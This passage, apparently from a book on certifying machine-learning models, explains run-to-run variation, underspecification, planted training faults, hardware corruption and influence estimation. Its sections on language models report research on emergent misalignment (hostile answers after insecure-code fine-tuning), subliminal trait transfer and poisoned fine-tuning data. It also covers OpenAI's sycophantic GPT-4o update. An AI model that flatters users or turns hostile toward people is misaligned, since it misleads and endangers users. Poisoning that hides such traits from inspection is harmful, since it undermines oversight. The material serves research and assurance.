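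Testing for rare failures would add to this work. If a model misplaces one runway in 100,000, engineers would have to show it 100,000 images, on average, to see one mistake. Doing this for all the models would mean checking about a trillion answers.

An engineer could reduce the testing by trying only each choice alone and then every pair, which takes 211 combinations, or 2,110 runs with ten seeds each. This is practical for small networks. Jordan (2023) trained 180,000 image classifiers for a single study, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*. But the shortcut fails if three or more choices have important joint effects, and it reveals only the effects that the engineers thought to measure.

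For large models, even a few repeats can take too much computing. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) studies the effect of first training a language model on artificial data. The experiments with 3-billion-parameter models alone used about 1.07 trillion tokens (the pieces of words that such models read), so the researchers ran most configurations only once. They repeated the most important one with two more seeds, and the main effect kept its direction and size.

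*Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) reports less reassuring results for the same sort of choice. Across three runs, some identical set-ups helped in one and hurt in another. The researchers who trained at 3 billion parameters suggest that their large batches of data reduced the noise, which might explain the difference in results. Whatever the reason, a developer who trained only once could have misjudged whether the choice was a good one.

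### Identical recipes, different models

In 2020, Pham and colleagues compared training runs that differed only in randomness. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) reports that deliberate randomness, such as random starting weights, changed accuracy by up to 10.8%, even after Pham and colleagues had set aside the weaker models. Hardware and software alone, through effects such as rounding, changed overall accuracy by up to 2.9% and accuracy on a single category of input by up to 52.4%. The change within a single category is more worrying for a certifier, because an overall score would hide it.

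In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) tested each source of randomness in training separately. For each source, they trained 100 networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten categories (50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing), varying that source and holding the others fixed. Starting weights, data order, random alterations to the images and tiny irregularities in the graphics software all had about the same effect. Accuracy was around 90%, with a standard deviation between 0.22 and 0.25 percentage points, and two networks typically disagreed on more than 10% of the test images.

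Summers and Dinneen then changed one weight by the smallest amount a computer can represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After three passes through the data, the original and altered networks differed in accuracy by 10.42 percentage points. By the end of training, the gap had narrowed to about 0.1 points. When they repeated this with many different weights, the finished networks varied roughly as much as if every source of randomness in training had varied.

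Summers and Dinneen also found that variation was nearly as high when the randomness began only after 50 of the 500 passes. This does not necessarily contradict the quickly fading sensitivity that Kwok and colleagues saw, because they made one change and kept everything else identical afterwards, whereas Summers and Dinneen let the randomness continue to the end.

The pattern also appears in language models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) compared 50 small ones, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. Overall accuracy was similar across seeds, apart from two runs in which the loss suddenly jumped during training. But agreement between seeds on individual multiple-choice answers was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo et al., 2026) found that retraining on the same data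 with a new seed changed which harmful requests a model refused.

Coakley and Gundersen ran 186 experiments with 100 random seeds each and looked at the runs that performed unusually badly. They counted a run as an outlier if its result fell well outside the range of the middle half of results. Models that forecast quantities such as traffic produced nearly three times as many bad outliers as image classifiers. Among image classifiers, good average accuracy did not indicate consistent results. Studies usually compare three to ten seeds, which is too few to find such outliers reliably.

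Some effects of training do repeat from run to run. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes a period in a language model's training when the model does worse than chance on one task. The dip appeared in all nine runs the researchers checked, whether they had changed the seed, the data order or the starting weights. Engineers can therefore learn some regularities by experiment, even when they can't derive them.

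### How much of the variation is harmless?

Jordan argues that most of the variation in ordinary training is harmless. In 60,000 full-length runs on CIFAR-10, the best and worst networks differed by 1.4 percentage points in test accuracy. Jordan split the test images into two halves to check whether the high-scoring networks were better in general. The top quarter of networks on one half scored only 0.02 points above average on the other, so their high scores came mostly from luck with the particular images.

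Each network's mistakes on different images seemed to be almost independent of each other. For example, 36.2% of the networks recognised one difficult image and 60.7% recognised another. If these results were independent, 21.97% should have recognised both, and 21.83% did. Jordan estimated that the standard deviation of accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would be only 0.033 points, compared with 0.149 on the test set.

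This variation is even predictable. For tasks with two categories, Jordan derived the approximate formula

variance of test accuracy between runs ≈ error rate / (2 × number of test images)

For a 2% error rate and 10,000 images, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. It assumes that the networks hardly differ in true accuracy and are calibrated as a group, so that of the pictures that 30% of the networks label as cats, about 30% show cats. It closely matched the results on 511 two-category versions of CIFAR-10.

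In ordinary training, the seed hardly changes the average error rate, which helps a certifier who needs that figure. This is less helpful for a fault tree, because networks trained with different seeds still fail on different images.

Jordan also found exceptions. Doubling the learning rate from its best value raised the spread in test accuracy only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but Jordan estimated that the variance in true accuracy increased fivefold. Some fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further for a new task, was much less stable. True accuracy varied by about 2.08 points for one large language model, compared with 0.21 for a smaller version of the same model.

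More recently, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reported that variation between fine-tuning runs was about twice as large as the usual error bar, which accounts only for the limited number of test questions. If mistakes were independent, as in Jordan's ordinary runs, the variation should have been no larger than that error bar. So these models probably differed in real quality.

### Same score, different behaviour

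Jordan's other exception was images unlike the training data. For networks trained on photographs, the estimated spread in true accuracy was 0.034 points on similar photographs and 0.257 points on sketches. Engineers are limited here by their data as well as their computing power.

For example, suppose a detector adds up two cues, the brightness of a runway's painted markings (x₁) and of its lights (x₂), with weights w₁ and w₂. In the only training example, both cues are 1 and the correct output is 3. Training changes the two weights by equal amounts until they add up to 3. If they start at 0 and 0, they end at 1.5 and 1.5. If they start at 2 and 0, they end at 2.5 and 0.5. Both models are right whenever the cues are equal. But on a runway with bright markings and no lights, where x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0, the first model outputs 3 and the second outputs 5, and no computation on the same data can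 determine which is better.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on test data resembling the training data. In one of its examples, early infection counts in an epidemic determine only the difference between the transmission and recovery rates. Many pairs of rates fit those counts equally well, but the peaks they predict can differ by orders of magnitude.

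They then trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. On ordinary test images, accuracy averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. A larger model trained on much more data did better on the pixelated images, but its accuracy still varied far more on them than on ordinary ones.

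The same thing happened with a model that looks for eye disease in retinal photographs. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions, changing only the random starting point of the last stage, and tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. Accuracy varied more between versions on that camera than on the standard test. Two versions had about equally reliable confidence scores on the familiar cameras, but the reliability of their scores differed markedly on the new one.

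With underspecification, one version of a model may work well and another badly, and developers can't tell them apart with the usual test. An ordinary gap in the data, by contrast, might make every version fail in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that developers should test directly for each behaviour that the application requires. If a detector has to work on wet runways, its developers need to test the finished model on wet runways, even if an earlier version from the same recipe passed.

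## What happens when a known fault is put into training?

Researchers can study a training fault by planting it on purpose, so they know the cause and only have to look for the effect. The model may give more wrong answers on a test set, it may behave differently in situations the test set leaves out, or the aircraft or car that contains it may become less safe. One of these effects can occur without the others. A runway detector could lose a percentage point of accuracy on images taken 20 kilometres out, where the pilot has plenty of time to notice a mistake. It could also keep its test-set accuracy but fail on one wet runway at night.

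### Collecting real mistakes

Before planting faults, researchers need to know which mistakes people really make. Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, read 1,059 public discussions and code changes by developers using popular machine-learning software. Only 149 concerned a fault specific to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Interviews with 20 researchers and developers produced another 226 examples.

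They sorted the faults into 92 types, such as a wrong learning rate, a missing layer or unbalanced training data. Twenty-seven types came up only in the interviews. Developers who ask for help online mostly describe problems with their code, so an engineer who relied on public reports would miss many mistakes in data and training.

The taxonomy lists causes, but a failure modes and effects analysis must also list their effects. To find those effects, someone has to train models with the faults deliberately introduced.

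### Planting a fault

Programmers have long planted faults in ordinary software to check how good their tests are, a technique called mutation testing. For example, a programmer might change "and" to "or" in the earlier instruction "if the pedal is down and the wheel is turning, send pressure", then run the tests again. A test with the pedal down and the wheel stopped would detect this fault, because the original program sends no pressure and the altered one does. If every test still passes, the tests are too weak to detect the fault.

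In *DeepCrime*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021) derived 35 kinds of change from real faults and built 24 of them into a tool of the same name, which edits the training program or its data before training starts. The tool can mislabel a chosen percentage of one category, delete part of the data, lower the learning rate or swap the loss function.

Detecting such a fault is harder than detecting a wrong "or". A new seed alone changes some answers, so a changed answer doesn't show that anything is wrong. DeepCrime therefore trains the original model 20 times and the faulty one 20 times and compares the two sets of scores. A fault counts as detected only if it passes two checks. A difference that large must have less than a 5% chance of arising if the fault had no effect, and the difference must also be big enough compared with the ordinary variation between runs:

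d = (difference between the average scores) / (standard deviation between runs) ≥ 0.5

With 20 training runs on each side, an ordinary significance test detects a fault only if d is at least about 0.64. Jordan found a spread of about 0.15 percentage points between runs, so the average accuracy would have to fall by about 0.1 points, or ten images in 10,000. A fault that spoiled five images in 10,000 would usually be mistaken for noise. Halving the smallest detectable drop would take four times as many training runs, as well as a lower threshold for d.

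### Faults that stay hidden

Humbatova and colleagues tried DeepCrime on five models, which read handwritten digits, recognised speakers, predicted film ratings, estimated where an eye was looking and steered a simulated car. They tested 670 versions of the faults and trained each 20 times, for 13,400 trainings in all. For each kind of fault, they worked out what share of the possible settings (such as the percentage of wrong labels) had a detectable effect on performance. These are some of the results, measured on the training data, where a model is most sensitive to changes:

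| Planted fault | Digits | Speakers | Film ratings | Gaze | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 97% | 97% | 94% | 88% | 81% |
| Missing data | 97% | 94% | 94% | 75% | 87% |
| Learning rate too low | 81% | 0% | 69% | 50% | 56% |
| Data made less balanced | 91% | 0% | 38% | 1% | 0% |
| Different method of setting the starting weights | 31% | 8% | not applicable | 58% | 0% |
| No validation set | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

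Wrong labels and missing data had a detectable effect on every model. Most other faults affected some models but not others. For example, making the data less balanced nearly always affected the digit reader but never the steering model. Nobody could therefore write an entry for "unbalanced data" that holds for every model, like the one an engineer can look up for a meter valve that fails closed.

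Nobody detected the missing validation set, the second set of examples that developers use to compare trained versions. This is unsurprising because, unless the training program uses those examples to decide when to stop, removing them doesn't change the weights. It just leaves developers with less evidence for choosing between versions.

Whether a fault stays hidden also depends on the test. The digit reader's full test set caught every fault that the training data revealed. Humbatova and colleagues then kept only the 4,813 of the 10,000 images that the model classified with complete confidence, and this easier test caught 12% of the faults. For the steering model, the full test set caught 77%, but they caught none with a set of 1,000 images on which the model's errors already varied widely.

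All these results concern accuracy or prediction error. The steering model comes closest to a safety question, but the measurement was the difference between predicted and recorded steering angles, not whether the car stayed on the road. Averages can also hide which inputs a fault affects. One version of the steering model was trained with wrong labels for 18.75% of a group of steering angles. Its overall performance changed detectably, but any single image was very unlikely to expose the fault.

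Since retraining is slow, some researchers alter the weights of a finished model instead. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, cite comparisons in which this was 61 and 150 times faster than retraining. But when they checked which test inputs exposed each fault, they found that faults planted before training resembled real ones much more closely than faults made by altering weights. This fits the French group's experience that training is the hard part to predict.

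Real faults are also hard to find. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues, 2024) examined 305 supposedly real faults from five published collections. Only 47 (15.4%) matched their sources in code, repair and data and also used realistic data. In one case, a programmer had asked why a model that predicted toxicity never gave a negative answer. The collection's builders didn't have the programmer's data, so they took the list of correct answers from the question, split it into eight columns and trained on that. After relaxing the data conditions for errors that didn't depend on the data, Jahangirova and colleagues tried to reproduce 90 faults and succeeded with 49.

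### Working back from a bad model

Fault localisation instead starts with a model that performs badly and tries to find which of the developer's choices caused the problem. Some tools monitor the loss, weights and gradients during training and compare them with known symptoms. Others check the network's design against a set of rules without training it.

*An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (Humbatova, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared four fault-finding tools on 22 faulty models, nine with real faults and 13 with planted ones. DeepFD had the highest average recall, 0.31, which means it found 31% of the faults on average. A different tool had the highest precision, 0.23, so fewer than a quarter of its fault reports were correct. For 20 of the 22 models, one tool, UMLAUT, recommended ending the network with a softmax, an operation that turns outputs into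 probabilities. In 73% of those cases, the network already ended with one.

The tools score better if a developer accepts repairs other than the known one. Humbatova and colleagues changed the settings of each faulty model one at a time, trained every variant ten times and kept those that did at least as well as the known repair. They found an average of 69 alternatives for each planted fault and 28 for each real one. When they counted these as correct, DeepFD's recall rose to 0.61.

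This helps a developer who wants a more accurate model, but it's awkward for a certifier. If dozens of different changes would cure the same symptom, the certifier can't identify the original fault from the symptom. The repaired models also may not be equivalent, because they were compared only on average performance.

Language models have since improved on these tools. In *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4, now an old model, reached an average recall of 0.91 and took the least time. GPT-4 may have had an advantage on the real faults, which came from a public website for programmers and could have been in its training data. Even so, the result suggests that much of the earlier difficulty lay in the tools. Kim and colleagues also found that trying settings at random often repaired the models better than the most advanced repair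 tool from software engineering.

These tools mostly check the model's design, but many faults lie elsewhere. *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) reports that FL4Deep, a tool that also covers the data and the deployed system, did better than four others on 83 of 100 faulty samples. *torchtest2* (2026) presents a program that checks a model before training. Such a check could not catch 15 of 18 errors that had spoiled training without any warning. The 15 included data lost in transfers between processors and a missing instruction to reset the gradient after each step.

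Engineers can find some of these faults by other means. Silent mistakes are common in software that spreads the training of a large model over many processors. For example, an operation may receive outdated or wrongly scaled numbers. *TTrace* (2025) describes a checker that detected all 11 bugs of this kind that its developers had reproduced from old versions of two widely used programs. The checker also found three new bugs, which the chipmaker Nvidia confirmed. But confirming a bug doesn't show how it affected the models that the program had already trained.

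### When the hardware is wrong

Training can go wrong without a human mistake. A defective chip sometimes returns a wrong result with no error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites reports from two developers. Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 to silent data corruption, a count that excludes any corruption that didn't stop the run. Google estimated that silent data corruption occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini.

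To see what the rest might do, Ma and colleagues borrowed 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's checks. They paired each with a healthy machine and ran the same training program on both, with every calculation in a fixed order. Healthy machines produced identical results under these conditions, so any difference within a pair had to come from the defective hardware.

The errors in a single step were small, and even on the worst machine the gradient differed from the correct one by at most 5.1% of its size. But over many steps the weights drifted away from those on the healthy machine, while the loss stayed almost the same. One machine made no errors for 450 steps, and then its weights began to drift quickly. Most of the machines drifted at similar rates even though some made far more errors than others. Ma and colleagues suggest that the errors only push training onto a different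 path, and that the shape of the loss then makes the weights drift further apart.

They also fine-tuned a language model, Mistral-7B, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the models from defective machines scored about as well as the healthy machine's model, and disagreed with it no more than did another healthy model trained on the same questions in a different order. But on one set of questions, one defective machine produced a model with zero accuracy. Its loss had jumped just before training ended. On two other machines the loss jumped earlier, and training had time to recover.

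A fault's immediate effect can also be a poor predictor of its final effect. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time in 1% of the training steps of two small language models, targeting different parts of the calculation. A language model compares numbers called queries and keys to determine which earlier words matter, then combines other numbers, called values, from those words. Corrupting the values caused large jumps in the loss, which then faded. Corrupting the queries and keys barely moved the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end of training, so a developer who watched for jumps would have caught the less harmful fault.

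Many computers store a gradient in a format with eight binary digits for its exponent. If a fault flips digit j of the exponent, counting from zero, it multiplies the gradient by 2 to the power 2ʲ if the digit was 0, and divides it by the same factor if the digit was 1. In a gradient of 0.001, digit 3 is 0, so flipping it multiplies the gradient by 2⁸ and gives 0.256. Digit 4 is 1, so flipping it divides the gradient by 2¹⁶ and gives about 0.000000015. The inflated gradient distorts the update, while the shrunken one only drops out of it. Xia and colleagues therefore scale up the loss by a power of two, which moves the gradients into a range where more of these flips shrink them. They also run the vulnerable query and key calculations twice. Together with a check on the other calculations, these measures slowed training by 1.65% to 6.76%.

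Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) use a similar remedy in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*. Their program checks for suspicious changes to the weights and repeats the last training step when it finds one. This limited the damage in models with up to 1.3 billion weights.

Engineers can do this because every multiplication has one right answer, so they can correct the error without working out what it would have done to the model. They can't treat a learning rate of 0.12 or a shortage of wet runways in the training data this way, because no second calculation gives the correct choice. The hardware experiments measured only loss, weights and answers to test questions, and none of them tested a damaged model in a larger system.

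### Narrow data, broad behaviour

Some of the clearest changes in behaviour come from language models, which people can question on almost any subject. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without saying so. The examples contained nothing else objectionable. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would wish for or what it thought about humans and AI.

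The model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers, meaning hostile to people or in favour of harming them, about 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers, and neither did a version trained on secure code. Another version was trained on examples in which the user asked for insecure code to teach a class about security. The code was just as insecure, but that model did not become misaligned. So the effect depended on the context in which the assistant wrote the insecure code, and not only on the code.

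A reviewer who found insecure code in the training data would probably have tested whether the model wrote more of it, and would have had little reason to ask the model about the future of humanity. Test accuracy would not have revealed the problem either, since a model can write working code and still give hostile answers. Betley and colleagues measured behaviour in conversation, and such a model's effect on the safety of a larger system depends on what the model controls there.

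Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the effect varies a good deal from question to question. The model's internal signals for a question before the narrow training partly predicted how misaligned its answers to that question would be afterwards. The researchers also tried different learning schedules to find one that taught the narrow task equally well with less harm elsewhere, but found no strong example. A developer might use such signals to choose which questions to test, but someone would still have to suspect the data.

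### A trait hidden in numbers

A careful reader of the insecure-code data could see that something was wrong. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) used data without that clue. They told one language model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the answers that consisted of numbers and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on them. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

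They repeated this with a misaligned teacher. They removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, but the student still gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time. The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different original models.

The earlier runway detector with two cues, markings (x₁) and lights (x₂), can show how this is possible. Suppose the teacher and the student both start with weights of 1.5 and 1.5, and somebody then raises the teacher's first weight to 1.9, so that it reacts more strongly to markings. The student trains only on the teacher's answer for x₁ = x₂ = 1, which is 3.4. Training raises both of its weights equally, to 1.7. Now show it a runway with bright markings and no lights, where x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0. Its output has risen from 3 to 3.4, halfway to the teacher's 3.8, although it never saw such a runway in training. (It also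 reacts more strongly to lights, which the teacher does not.)

More generally, let δ be the difference between the teacher's weights and the shared starting weights. With the squared error, the student's first step on an input x is 2η(x·δ)x. To find out how far this step goes in the teacher's direction, multiply it by δ:

2η(x·δ)²

A square is never negative, so no choice of input can push the student the opposite way. Cloud and colleagues proved a similar result for one small training step in neural networks with the same starting weights. The proof doesn't establish how strong a particular trait will be after thousands of steps.

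The training method also seems to matter. The effect has appeared in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models and two smaller open models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect in open models to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. If so, an engineer could not tell from a list of numbers alone whether it would pass on a trait, because the same list might do so under one training method and not under another. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service, so outsiders can't easily check whether LoRA also explains the effect in its models.

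Later work gives further reason not to rely on inspecting data. Balcells Obeso and colleagues found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training on data that passed a safety screen can still misalign a model. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (November 2026), Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data to deliberately corrupted data can make the corrupted data more harmful.

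### When good training carries over

Training on a narrow subject can also improve behaviour elsewhere. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. When they then put the models themselves into fictional dilemmas, misbehaviour fell almost to zero. The models had applied what they learned from giving advice to their own actions, as the researchers had hoped.

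Kutasov and colleagues had less success with a more direct approach. Training models on cases that closely resembled the test improved their test scores but not their results in separate audits. A certifier who saw only the test scores might have approved either model. The audits were useful because they examined behaviour the training had not targeted.

Anthropic's later judgement was less encouraging. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote for the company's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed it only in narrow contexts, whereas training on insecure code, which nobody intended as a lesson in character, had affected models' answers on many subjects.

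### A laboratory's account of its own mistake

Outside experiments, developers usually notice the behaviour first and then have to look for the fault. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company began withdrawing it three days later and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

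The update combined several changes, one of which rewarded the model during training for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have weakened the main reward that had limited flattery.

The model did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought that it felt slightly wrong, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release specifically measured flattery, and the company released the model.

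Afterwards, the company described the behaviour and named the likely causes. It presented its explanation as an early assessment, and did not work out how much each change had contributed or how much the flattery had harmed users. It solved the immediate problem by restoring the previous version, which did not require knowing exactly which change was to blame.

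## Can the influence of training data be calculated or bounded?

Unlike OpenAI, an engineer may have no earlier model to restore, but can still retrain without the suspected fault and compare the results. Each retraining shows the effect of only one change, though, and testing each image in a set of 50,000 would take at least 50,000 retrainings. Statisticians have had a formula for estimating these effects without retraining since the 1970s. If it or its successors work on neural networks, the French group's claim that tracing training faults is intractable was too broad, at least for faults in the data.

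### The formula

Suppose training has found the weights θ* that make the average loss over N examples as small as possible. An influence function estimates the weights that training would have found without one of the examples, z:

θ without z ≈ θ* + (1/N) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ*)

- ∇ℓ(z, θ*) is the gradient of the loss on z alone. At the end of training the pulls of all the examples on the weights cancel out, and this is the pull that disappears with z.
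- H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It measures how firmly the data hold the weights in place, so multiplying by its inverse turns a pull into a distance.
- 1/N is one example's share of the average.

An engineer estimates the effect on a test input by multiplying the change in the weights by the gradient of the loss on that input.

In the simplest case, the model is a single number θ, fitted to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 with the loss (θ − x)². The best θ is their mean, 4. To remove the 10, the engineer needs the gradient of the loss at 10, which is 2 × (4 − 10) = −12, and the second derivative, which is 2. The formula gives a new θ of 4 + ¼ × ½ × (−12) = 2.5.

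The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the formula gives only three quarters of the actual change. It falls short because it uses the curvature from all four examples, but only three remain after removing the 10. For a mean, the formula always gives (N − 1)/N of the change, so with 10,000 examples the error would be 0.01%.

The estimated effect on a test input can be much less accurate. If the test value is 3, the loss at θ = 4 is 1 and its gradient is 2. The formula predicts a change of 2 × (−1.5) = −3, which would make the loss −2, although a squared loss can't be negative. The true loss at θ = 2 is 1, the same as before. The formula is a linear approximation around the current weights, and removing a quarter of the data moves the weights too far for it to be accurate.

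The formula assumes that the change is small, that the loss is strictly convex (shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point), and that training has reached that point. Neural networks usually break the last two assumptions. Even the loss of the earlier two-cue runway detector has no single lowest point. The detector's only training example requires w₁ + w₂ = 3, so the loss stays the same if one weight rises and the other falls by the same amount. Both rows of H are (2, 2), so H has no inverse. Engineers usually use damping, which adds a small number to each diagonal entry of H so that an inverse exists. They also have to approximate the inverse, because H has a trillion entries for a network with a million weights.

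### Why the estimates failed on deep networks

While the French group was still at work, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared such estimates with the results of retraining in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. For a network with 2,600 weights that read handwritten digits, the correlation between the two was 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. It was 0.24 for ResNet-50, a much deeper network, on the same task, and below 0.15 on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs.

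The results also depended on details of training. One small network had a correlation of 0.97 when its developers penalised large weights, which brings the loss closer to a bowl shape, and 0.51 when they did not. Deep networks trained on CIFAR-10 had higher correlations than those trained on digits, in several cases above 0.6 for the hardest test image for the model.

Part of the problem on ImageNet was the retraining used to check the influence estimates. When Basu and colleagues trained their model for two more passes through the data without removing any photographs, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. A change that large could easily hide the effect of removing one of the 1.2 million photographs.

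Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the mismatch into five parts. Three of them accounted for most of it:

- Retraining starts from the original starting weights, while the formula considers only solutions near the finished ones.
- Damping keeps the estimated weights close to their old values.
- Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its lowest point, so a retrained network also changes simply because it trains for longer.

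The straight-line approximation and the inexact inverse mattered much less. The calculation gave a fairly accurate estimate of what would happen if someone took the finished model and made it do worse on z while keeping its weights and its other predictions as close as possible to what they were. For a network called ResNet-20, the estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the effect of this change, but only 0.09 with the effect of retraining from scratch.

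Bae and colleagues point out that this is still useful for finding mislabelled examples. But a certifier wants to know how the runway detector would turn out if it were retrained without the mistake.

### Differentiating the whole training run

A newer method answers the retraining question directly. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, attach a multiplier mᵢ to the loss on each training example, equal to 1 if the example is present and 0 if it is absent. Training then becomes one very long calculation that starts from the multipliers and ends with the loss f on a chosen test input. After running it, the computer works back from the last step to the first, using the chain rule to find how much each multiplier affected f. For any set S of examples, the estimate is

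f without S ≈ f − Σ ∂f/∂mᵢ, added up over the examples in S

MAGIC doesn't require the loss to be convex or training to have converged, because the derivative follows the steps that training actually took. It is still a linear estimate, so for the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 it also gives 2.5 if training converges.

The effect of small changes to the training data can be predicted very accurately. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 500 images from the 50,000 in CIFAR-10 and retrained an image classifier each time. The correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best older methods. The correlation was 0.97 when they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, while the older methods did no better than guessing. The predictions became less accurate when they removed 20% of the data.

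These results may seem surprising, since Summers and Dinneen found that the smallest possible change to one weight can lead to a different network. MAGIC avoids part of this problem by fixing the starting weights, the order of the data and every other source of randomness, so it predicts how one particular model would have changed. It also requires smooth training, in which a small change to the data changes the derivatives only slightly. Many standard training programs aren't smooth, and adapting one can take work. A simple remedy is to start the analysis after a few hundred training steps. This fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that training is most sensitive at the very beginning, but the analysis then leaves out the influence of whatever the model learned in those steps.

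The main obstacle to calculating the influence of training data is the amount of computing required. Each test input needs its own backward calculation, which takes three to five times as long as training the model. Covering 10,000 test images would take as much computing as training the model 30,000 to 50,000 times.

In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this computation. They used each backward calculation to measure a weighted combination of many test inputs, then estimated the influence on each input from a limited number of combinations. With a full calculation for each of 500 test images, the average correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.91 after removing 1% of CIFAR-10 and 0.78 after removing 5%. With a fifth as many calculations, it dropped to 0.45 and 0.37. For a language model with 92 million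 weights, fine-tuned on 2,048 passages, the full method scored above 0.99 and the reduced one about 0.55. With limited computation, an engineer therefore has to choose between accurate predictions for a few inputs and rough predictions for many.

### Groups of examples and missing ones

MAGIC estimates the effect of removing a group of training examples by adding up their individual influences. Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, warns that this may fail when many closely related examples are removed, although it works for random ones. Suppose 1,000 of a detector's training images show wet runways. Removing one hardly matters, because the other 999 contain much the same information, so each image's influence is close to zero. The 1,000 influences may therefore add up to very little, even though a detector trained without any of these images might never learn to find a wet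 runway.

Gunn proposes a method that also uses higher derivatives, which describe how examples act together. It comes with a proof that the error can be made as small as the engineer likes, provided the higher derivatives shrink quickly enough. Halving the error takes roughly four times as much computing and storage. Gunn has checked the assumption about higher derivatives only in minimal experiments with a tiny language model. By that account, no existing method can reach arbitrary accuracy on the training programs that developers use.

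Engineers might also start with a bad answer and use influence to look for the training examples that caused it. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested how well this works with three of the approximations that need less computation. They removed every training sentence that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, and trained language models with and without those sentences to find which test questions a model could answer only because of them. They then checked whether the methods identified those sentences as influential.

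On average the methods found relevant text, but the sentences they ranked highest did not always contain the pattern or the fact. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite a study of models with 7 and 35 billion weights, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. An engineer could use such a ranking to decide which data to inspect first, but it doesn't reliably identify the data that caused a fault.

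### A vote that a few examples cannot change

These methods all give estimates, but an engineer making a safety argument may prefer a guarantee, even one that covers less. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) provides one by training many models on separate parts of the data and combining their predictions by vote.

A fixed rule, called a hash function, turns the content of each example into a number that decides which part of the training data the example goes into. Adding or deleting an example therefore changes only one part. A separate model is trained on each part, with all randomness fixed, so the change can affect at most one model's vote.

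Suppose 51 models, each trained on a separate part of the training data, vote 33 to 18 that an image contains a runway. If seven models change sides, the vote is still 26 to 25 in favour, but an eighth change would reverse the answer. Altering seven training examples therefore cannot change the answer, provided that each stays in its original part. If the hash function that assigns images to parts uses their whole content, altering an image may move it to another part. That counts as one deletion and one insertion and can affect two votes, so the guarantee covers only three altered examples.

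For a detector that reports a position, engineers could take the median of the 51 answers instead of a vote. If the fault corrupted seven models, the median would still lie between the 19th and 33rd of the original answers in order of size. If those two answers were close together, the fault could move the reported position only slightly.

The engineer assumes that a bad example ruins a model completely and relies on the other models, much as the S18's designers relied on a second hydraulic circuit. Nobody then has to work out what the example actually does to the model.

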